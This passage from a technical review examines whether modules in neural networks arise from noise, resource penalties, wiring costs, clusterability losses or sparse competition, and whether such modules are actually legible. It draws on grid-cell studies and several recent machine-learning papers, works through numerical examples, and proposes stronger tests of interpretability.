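About 2 or 3 of 20 runs failed the test. In the simplest version of the alternative solution, each channel returns x² for positive inputs and −x² for negative ones, and the shared part ignores the sign of the total. This works perfectly on the training points, but at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −0.5 the two results cancel, so the network returns 1 instead of the correct 0.37. Both kinds of network have the same wiring and the same training performance, so an observer could not have used the wiring or the performance to tell which function a channel had learned.

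The researchers built the channels tested in the experiment and trained them with ordinary weight decay. They examined the wiring and overall performance of the modules that formed under noise. The wiring shows which input a group uses, but they did not ablate each group to check a stated function for it.

### Sharp boundaries from a smooth gradient

Sharp divisions can arise without an equally abrupt cause. Grid cells, which help animals find their way, fire at regularly spaced locations that form a triangular lattice. In the part of a rodent's brain that contains them, the spacing increases in steps from top to bottom. *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules* (Kang and Balasubramanian, 2019) gives an average ratio of 1.4 to 1.7 between successive spacings. Yet the cells' other known properties change gradually along the same axis.

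Khona, Chandra and Fiete (2025) explain the steps by peak selection. Local interactions between neurons make several spacings possible, and the gradual change in cell properties determines which one grows fastest. As a simplified example, suppose there are two spacings, and the growth rate of one falls steadily from 0.02 to 0.01 along the axis while that of the other rises from 0.01 to 0.02. At four-tenths of the way, the rates are 0.016 and 0.014, and after 5,000 steps of unchecked growth the first pattern is about 22,000 times stronger. At six-tenths, the second is stronger by the same factor. The dominant spacing therefore switches at the midpoint, where the rates are equal, even though the rates themselves change smoothly.

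Other models produce discrete modules in different ways. Kang and Balasubramanian combine a smooth increase in the distance over which neurons inhibit one another with excitation along the axis. In *Selforganization of modular activity of grid cells* (Urdapilleta, Si and Treves, 2017), neurons form groups when they interact, whereas their spacings would otherwise vary gradually. Chandra argues that peak selection fits the existing data better than earlier models. In MIT News' *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems*, Khona describes the testable prediction that there may be no gene or cell property that changes abruptly at the boundary between two modules.

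The switch in this model occurs at a definite boundary in space, not at a critical moment in training. The gradient also makes the cells different from the start, so the model doesn't explain how identical units would separate. A person can describe a grid module by its spacing, and these models explain where the spacing comes from, but they don't test what the rest of the brain uses it for.

### Few connections and few neurons

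Scarce resources can act like noise by penalising every connection. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes an experiment in which Clune and colleagues evolved networks to recognise patterns on the two halves of an eight-pixel retina. Selection for performance alone produced non-modular networks, but adding selection for fewer connections produced modular ones.

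Penalizing energy use has a similar effect, depending on the data. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, derive exact conditions under which a simple energy-efficient network is modular, meaning that each neuron encodes a single variable that a person could name. These conditions apply to the best possible network, however, and don't predict when training would move a network between mixed and modular solutions.

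In the two-group experiment described at the start, Béna and Goodman imposed the separation themselves. The network had to report one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise, so each group needed only one bit from the other, indicating whether the other group's digit was odd or even.

The specialisation score measures how much more closely each group is tied to one digit than to the other. Suppose a second network can read a group's own digit 95 per cent of the time and the other digit 50 per cent of the time, which become 0.94 and 0.44 after a correction for guessing. If the other group has the same scores with the digits swapped, the network's score is the difference, 0.5. Scores based on silencing a group or on its patterns of activity gave similar results, which suggests that all three measure something real.

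Specialisation rose sharply only near the maximum of the structural score Q, partly because of how Q is defined. With 25 neurons in each group, there are 625 possible connections in each direction. One connection gives a Q of 0.498, ten give 0.484, and 69 give about 0.4, so a small range of Q covers everything from almost no communication between the groups to a good deal of it. When specialisation is plotted against the fraction of possible connections that are present, on a logarithmic scale, it falls as communication becomes denser, with no identified critical point.

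When each group received its own digit, the number of connections between the groups affected specialisation most. When both groups received both digits, specialisation was much weaker and depended mostly on the size of the groups. They divided the work once a single group was too small to recognise both digits. If the two digits were usually the same, the groups did not specialise even when resources were short, because recognising one digit revealed much about the other.

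Specialisation was also higher when the groups shared an output than when they competed to supply the answer. In the competitive version, one group often supplied most of the answers and so needed information about both digits. Béna and Goodman note that the groups are also specialised in a sense when one supplies the answers and the other assists, but their tests measure only specialisation by digit.

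The same limit applies to legibility. The tests can show that a group carries or needs information about a digit, because the experimenters chose the digits in advance. They don't show how the group recognises a digit, and they would miss a function that nobody thought to look for.

A group's specialisation can change while the network processes a single pair of images. When the groups exchanged information over many connections, specialisation dropped as soon as communication began. With noisy images it kept falling, because each step brought new information worth sharing. Noise in the input had the opposite effect to the noise inside the networks of McCourt and Qian. When only one digit was visible, both groups began to specialise in it. The second group switched to its own digit once that appeared, so a label for this group would have to include the step at which it applies.

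## Can training be changed so that the modules are legible?

Qian and colleagues obtained modules without noise by adding a penalty to the loss. Researchers who want networks they can read have made similar changes. Some penalise connections, some make groups of units compete for each input, and some remove as many weights as possible. These experiments can test more than observation can, because a second network trained without the change serves as a control. If modular training makes modules legible, people should be able to predict more about the modular network than about the control, but most of the experiments measure something easier.

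### Keeping connections short

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) describes two early attempts to make networks more clusterable, with stronger connections within groups of units and weaker ones between groups. One adds a penalty during training, and the other starts training from weights that already form clusters. Both worked on simple networks with little loss of accuracy. The researchers hoped this would make the clusters easier for engineers to interpret.

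Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave each unit a position in space and added a cost for wiring:

cost = Σ (length of connection × |weight|)

A weight of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the penalty over a distance of 3 but only 0.5 over a distance of 1. This explicitly breaks permutation symmetry, because swapping two units changes the lengths of their connections, and therefore the penalty, even though the output stays the same. Gradient descent can't move a unit that starts in a bad position, so the method periodically swaps pairs of units if doing so lowers the penalty.

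On simple formulas, the networks sent independent inputs along separate pathways, and a person could see the modules in a drawing of the connections. For f(g(x), h(y)), for example, the drawing showed separate parts for g and h. But as the two-channel networks of Qian and colleagues showed, a person can see from the wiring where signals travel without learning how the network changes them.

### Groups that hardly interact

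Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, measure the separation of groups directly. They divide the units on both sides of a weight matrix into groups and calculate

C = (sum of squared weights within groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

C is the sum of the squared weights within groups divided by the sum of all the squared weights. If two weights of 0.9 lie within groups and two of 0.3 run between them, C is 1.62/1.80, or 0.9. Training minimises the usual loss minus λC, where λ sets the strength of the reward for separation. Because C depends only on the relative sizes of the weights, a network can raise it by strengthening the connections within groups without weakening those between them.

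Ordinary training produces little separation of this kind. When Golechha and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to find the best two groups in a trained image classifier, C was about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division. They chose four equal groups in advance for the modular networks and used a λ of 40. A small transformer trained this way still solved modular addition completely, with every component fully separated. A version of the language model Gemma that they trained further on chemistry questions performed worse with the penalty than without it.

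The researchers tested what each group did by running the network with only that group switched on, which shows whether it is sufficient for a task, and with only that group switched off, which shows whether it is necessary. In a classifier of small photographs, one group was sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. But groups in a network trained without the penalty also specialised in particular classes. In Gemma, hardly any group specialised in a category of chemistry question, with or without the penalty. Béna and Goodman likewise found that separate wiring did not guarantee separate functions in their hand-built groups.

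The groups in GPT-2, an older language model, became less interchangeable. In the ordinary model, three or four groups could often make the same correct prediction on their own, while in the modular model usually only one or two could. But the modular groups were not self-sufficient. In one layer, for 80 per cent of the samples, no single group could make the correct prediction.

The clearest benefit was smaller circuits, a circuit being the part of a network needed for a particular answer. Golechha and colleagues removed connections one after another, keeping only those that affected the recognition of a given class. The circuits in the ordinary image classifier had 61.25 per cent more parameters on average than those in the modular one. The penalty discourages only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters, or less than 0.4 per cent, so the researchers conclude that training with it reorganised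 the circuits. This argument is strong if the circuits are large, but if they have only a few thousand parameters, 1,024 missing connections could account for much of the difference.

A smaller circuit gives an analyst less to study, and Golechha and colleagues use circuit size as a proxy for interpretability. The proxy is imperfect, because the toy model of superposition has only two hidden units and each mixes five features. They also argue that separate groups have room for far fewer nearly perpendicular directions, so a sparse autoencoder would have fewer candidates to search, but they did not test this by training autoencoders on modular networks. They conclude that the modules did not bring the interpretability benefits they had expected.

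The group that mainly recognised ships also helped with aeroplanes and birds, and the researchers point out that all three have a pointed front. A proper test could begin with the guess that the group detects this shape. If it does, blunting the bow of a ship in a photograph should weaken the group's response, while changing the sea behind the ship should not.

### Making modules compete

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, leave the weights unconstrained and control which units the network uses for each input. The simplest version of their method, Sparse Competitive Modules, divides a layer into blocks of equal size. Each block's energy is the Euclidean length of its vector of activations, so a block with activations of 3 and 4 has an energy of 5, and a block with activations of 1 and 2 has an energy of about 2.2.

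A softmax turns the energies into routing probabilities, here about 0.94 and 0.06. The network then keeps the block with the highest energy and sets the activations of the others to zero, which is called top-1 selection. Only the selected block learns from the error on that input.

Without intervention, this competition can collapse. A block that responds slightly more strongly than the others receives more inputs, learns more from them and then responds even more strongly. The small initial gap has a positive growth rate, as in the two-unit equation. If one of four blocks receives every input, the layer loses three-quarters of its capacity.

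Rossigneux and Haroun prevent collapse with a routing loss made from two entropies. The entropy of a list of probabilities, H(q) = −Σ q·ln q, is zero when one block has all the probability and highest when all the blocks have equal shares. The full loss is

task loss + α·[average of H(q) over inputs − H(average q)]

with α set to 0.1. The first entropy falls when the network makes a definite choice for each input. The second rises when the blocks receive equal shares of the batch as a whole. The calculation never uses the class labels, which enter only through the task loss.

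An example with two blocks shows why the method needs both terms:

| Routing | Average entropy per input | Entropy of average use | Routing loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input is split 50–50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Every input favours block 1 by 99 to 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Half favour block 1, half block 2, by 99 to 1 | 0.06 | 0.69 | −0.64 |

If the loss contained only the first entropy, sending every input to block 1 would score as well as dividing the inputs among the blocks. With both terms, sending every input to one block scores no better than weighting all blocks equally for every input, and the loss falls only when different inputs go to different blocks.

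The method can also be described as symmetry breaking, although Rossigneux and Haroun do not present it that way. At the start, the two blocks are interchangeable. Let the probability of choosing block 1 for a given input be ½ + δ. When δ is small, H(q) is about ln 2 − 2δ², so the routing loss is about −2 times the variance of δ across inputs. Swapping the blocks turns δ into −δ and leaves this loss unchanged. The gradient is zero when δ = 0 for every input, but the loss falls as soon as the router favours different blocks for different inputs, so this state is a saddle point of the routing loss. In practice, top-1 selection sends each input to a single block from the first step, and the random starting weights determine which block is chosen early on.

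### What the modules learned to separate

The main experiment used ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and a small convolutional network with three hidden layers of 512 units after its convolutions. The researchers divided the second of these layers into four modules. Accuracy was 57.84 per cent, compared with 58.77 per cent for ordinary training. A network trained with the clusterability penalty reached 57.67 per cent, so the two modular methods reduced accuracy by about the same amount. When the researchers applied competition to different layers in turn, it reduced accuracy only when applied to the first of the three, where the features may still have been too general to divide.

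Knowing which module was active reduced uncertainty about an image's class much more in the network trained with competition than in the other networks. Rossigneux and Haroun measured the average reduction, called mutual information, as 0.649 with competition, 0.049 with the clusterability penalty and 0.036 with ordinary training. The maximum for four modules is ln 4, or about 1.39. With competition, knowing the active module narrowed 100 equally likely classes to the equivalent of about 52, compared with about 96 for the ordinary network's strongest block. A perfect division into four would narrow them to 25.

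The modules also followed categories that a person would recognise, such as dogs and vehicles. Two classes from the same broad category used the same module about three times as often as expected by chance. These categories were used only to evaluate the result, so the network could have divided the images by brightness or background instead.

In separately trained networks with eight modules, 28 per cent of the pairs of classes that had shared a module in the four-module network also shared one, compared with about 14 per cent expected by chance. If each of the four modules had split into two equal halves, about 48 per cent of these pairs would have shared one. The eight-module division therefore only partly refines the four-module one, but independently trained networks do tend to group the same classes.

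In a further version, each unit belongs partly to several modules, and the modules compete for a fixed total width. In a comparison with four modules, this raised the mutual information from 0.41 to 0.64 and hardly changed accuracy. The figures above already include this version.

### Modules that work only together

In a control experiment, Rossigneux and Haroun trained a network with the same routing loss but left all its modules switched on. The network's energies still came to reflect the classes, so an observer could have labelled the modules. But the network depended on more than the strongest module for each image. It performed poorly when the researchers kept only that one, because no module had learned to work without the others.

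Switching on all the modules in a network trained with one active at a time also reduced accuracy, from 58.06 to 53.54 per cent, and from 59.42 to 36.24 per cent when two layers had modules. The unselected modules had never learned to respond usefully to those images, and their activity disturbed the result. So a module that handles dogs during normal use may respond unhelpfully to a picture of a bus, and a label such as "the dog module" is accurate only when the selection rule is in use.

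The researchers also tested whether the modules mattered most to the classes that used them. They assigned each class to the module it used most often, removed one module at a time, and compared the drop in accuracy on that module's classes with the drop on all other classes. The table gives the results for networks with four modules in each of two layers, along with the mutual information for the same settings.

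| Network and layer | Mutual information | Drop on own classes | Drop on other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, second layer | 0.049 | 32.22 | 21.64 | 10.58 |
| Competitive, second layer | 0.615 | 22.38 | 11.39 | 10.99 |
| Ordinary, third layer | 0.095 | 19.90 | 13.13 | 6.77 |
| Competitive, third layer | 0.307 | 27.32 | 9.17 | 18.15 |

In the second layer, competition raised the mutual information more than twelvefold but barely changed the difference in damage between a module's own classes and the others. The damage did become more selective in relative terms, with a module's own classes suffering about twice as much as the others, up from 1.5 times in the ordinary network. The third layer had half the mutual information of the second, yet removing its modules did much more selective damage. Mutual information is therefore a poor guide to how much each class depends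 on a module. These figures come from a single run of each network, so small differences may not be reliable.

The clusterability penalty produced an even larger difference in the second layer, 21.90 points, but one module there was responsible for 69 of the 100 classes and another for only three. With competition, each module was responsible for 23 to 28 classes. The balance term thus divided the work evenly, which is different from dividing it more sharply.

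Removing a module also lowered the scores of other classes by 9 to 11 points on average. Because only one module is active for each image, this suggests that the network also sends many images of those classes to the removed module.

### What mutual information leaves out

Mutual information describes which inputs reach a module, and a small example shows how little this says about what the module computes. Suppose a network has two modules and four equally common classes: beagles, poodles, buses and lorries. It sends all the dogs to module 1 and all the vehicles to module 2. Each matching pair of class and module has a probability of ¼, while independence would give it ¼ × ½ = ⅛. The mutual information is

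4 × ¼ × ln(¼ ÷ ⅛) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

This is the highest possible score for two modules. But the following three networks could all have it:

- In the first, module 1 tells the breeds apart by their coats.
- In the second, it uses the background, because most beagles in the training photographs stand on grass and most poodles sit indoors.
- In the third, it passes its input on almost unchanged, and a later layer tells the breeds apart.

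All three networks could classify ordinary photographs equally well, and removing module 1 would impair dog recognition in each. A photograph of a beagle on a sofa would distinguish the first two networks. The network should still classify it as a beagle if the module uses coats, but as a poodle if the module uses backgrounds. To identify the third network, a researcher would have to examine the module's output or replace the module with a simple copy of its input.

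A low score is just as ambiguous. A module that handled every close-up photograph, whatever its subject, would have no mutual information with class if close-ups were equally common in all classes. A person could still easily describe its role. Like the purity of a sparse autoencoder's atoms, the score depends on the categories the researcher chose.

*Clustering units in neural networks* found that groups of units based on the inputs that drive them had little in common with groups based on the units' effects on the output. A module defined by its inputs may therefore not match any single function later in the network.

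### Do experts divide text by topic or by grammar?

Mixture-of-experts models use selection on a larger scale. A small learned component, called a router, sends each input to a few of many groups of weights, called experts, so the model can have many more weights without using them all for every input. Rossigneux and Haroun included a learned router in their image experiments, with extra losses to keep it from overloading one module. With four modules, it did about as well as competition, with 57.6 per cent accuracy and mutual information of 0.50. With sixteen, its accuracy fell to 51.0 per cent and its mutual information was 0.90, compared with 56.8 per cent and 1.30 for competition. A router can produce experts that specialise by class, but adding one did not make the division sharper.

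These results are for photographs, and experts in a language model may divide their work differently. People might expect each expert to handle a topic, but an expert could instead handle a part of speech, a type of punctuation or a mixture with no simple description. Measured specialisation again depends on the choice of categories. Suppose half of a text is about medicine and half about law, each half contains equal numbers of nouns and verbs, and the router sends nouns to one expert and verbs to another. The experts then have a mutual information of 0.69 with word class and none with topic. A researcher who tested only topics would wrongly conclude that the experts had not specialised.

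Designers can avoid this problem by choosing the division themselves. Golechha and colleagues describe gradient routing, in which people decide in advance which expert will learn from which task. A user can later remove an ability by switching off its expert. But deciding which examples an expert learns from does not determine the method it learns for handling them.

### Subnetworks that can be recombined

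A penalty on the size of every weight requires no groups or router. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units to carry out five calculations on two numbers, a and b, at once. The calculations were a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), and each had its own part of the output. They added to the loss

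l · Σ (average of |w|ᵞ in each weight matrix)

where l sets the strength of the penalty and γ its form. With γ = 2 this is close to ordinary weight decay, but their main experiments used γ = 1.

Unlike ordinary weight decay, a penalty with γ = 1 favours units that carry one signal each. If the two linear units in the earlier example do so, their absolute weights add up to 2. If each carries an equal mixture of both signals, the four absolute weights are about 0.71 each and add up to 2.83. The γ = 1 penalty also keeps pushing small weights towards zero with full force, whereas the push from weight decay fades as a weight shrinks. Neither penalty breaks permutation symmetry, because neither depends on which unit carries which signal.

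To find the part of the network responsible for a calculation, Shi and colleagues set each weight to zero in turn and measured how much that calculation's output changed. In each matrix they kept the quarter of the weights with the largest effect, or fewer if many had no effect, and removed the rest at once. The remaining subnetwork usually kept most of its accuracy on its own calculation and lost accuracy on the others. The same held for tasks based on logic and on images of digits, and for a small transformer. With γ = 2, the subnetworks were larger and less accurate.

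They also scored how specific each important weight was to one of the five calculations. The score is 1 if the weight matters to only one calculation, 0.375 if it matters equally to two, and 0 if it matters equally to all five. With a penalty strength of 5, the median score in the deepest hidden-layer matrix rose from 0.52 after 1,000 passes through the data to 0.88 after 5,000. Without the penalty, it ended at 0.28. The first layer remained largely shared. The researchers measured the score only once every 1,000 passes, so the results do not show whether any part of the change was sudden.

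Their final experiment comes closest to testing legibility, because it uses a description to predict a new result. If one subnetwork adds and another multiplies, connecting them should produce a(a + b). The researchers passed the addition subnetwork's output, along with a, to the multiplication subnetwork without retraining either. In a second arrangement, they calculated a² and ab separately and sent both to the addition subnetwork. With strong penalties, both arrangements matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on this calculation.

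The prediction could have failed, but it does not depend much on modularity. The whole network can also add and multiply, so a researcher could run it twice in the same way, reading the sum from the first run and the product from the second. This control would show how much the separation contributes. Recombination also worked in networks trained without the penalty, although their subnetworks were larger.

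The accuracy figures are also easy to misread, because Shi and colleagues count correct bits, and random guessing gets half of them right. If a network gets 80 per cent of the bits right and its errors are independent, it gets all seven bits of an answer right only about 21 per cent of the time. The researchers chose the important weights and tested the subnetworks on the same examples, which may inflate the scores. They also compare each subnetwork with the full network trained under the same penalty, so these scores leave out any accuracy lost because of the penalty. In a separate test, a network that learned all five calculations together got 76 per cent of the bits right, compared with 87 per cent for five separate networks.

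The smallest subnetwork for a(a + b) contained about 2,200 of the network's 194,700 weights, or about 1.1 per cent. Shi and colleagues do not explain how these weights carry out the calculation. They took the label "addition" from the output on which they had trained the network. They confirmed that they had found weights sufficient for a known task, which is easier than discovering the function of an unfamiliar part.

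### Predicting the effect of a change

A stronger test would start with a module whose function nobody had specified. One group of people could study some of the images that activate it and write a description. Before the module was removed, a second group could use the description to predict which new images the network would get wrong without it, and what it would answer instead. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units would be the control, as in the tests of induction heads.

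Swapping a module's activity between images would test a description of it more precisely. If the module distinguishes dog breeds by their coats, replacing its activity for a beagle with its activity for a poodle should change the network's answer to "poodle" and not to "bus". Using its activity for another beagle in a different setting should leave the answer unchanged. Accuracy after removing the module can't show which information it carries, because removal destroys all of it.

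Researchers could also swap whole modules between separately trained networks. If two modules have the same description, swapping them should preserve the function they share. The surrounding layers may represent information differently, so researchers might first have to fit a simple translation between the two representations. They would need to fit the same kind of translation for an unrelated module as a control, in case the translation itself was performing the function.

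These tests should not rely only on categories chosen in advance. Golechha and colleagues suggest that their modules may have specialised at a different level from the classes and question types they examined, and propose automatic methods for finding the subtasks. Any description such a method produced would still need testing on new inputs.

To find out whether modular training itself helps, researchers would have to run the same tests on an ordinary network of equal accuracy, without telling participants which network was which. They should describe the ordinary network in whichever terms work best, whether units, directions or sparse autoencoder atoms. If people predicted the ordinary network's behaviour as well as the modular one's, the extra loss term would have made the modules tidier without making the network easier to understand.
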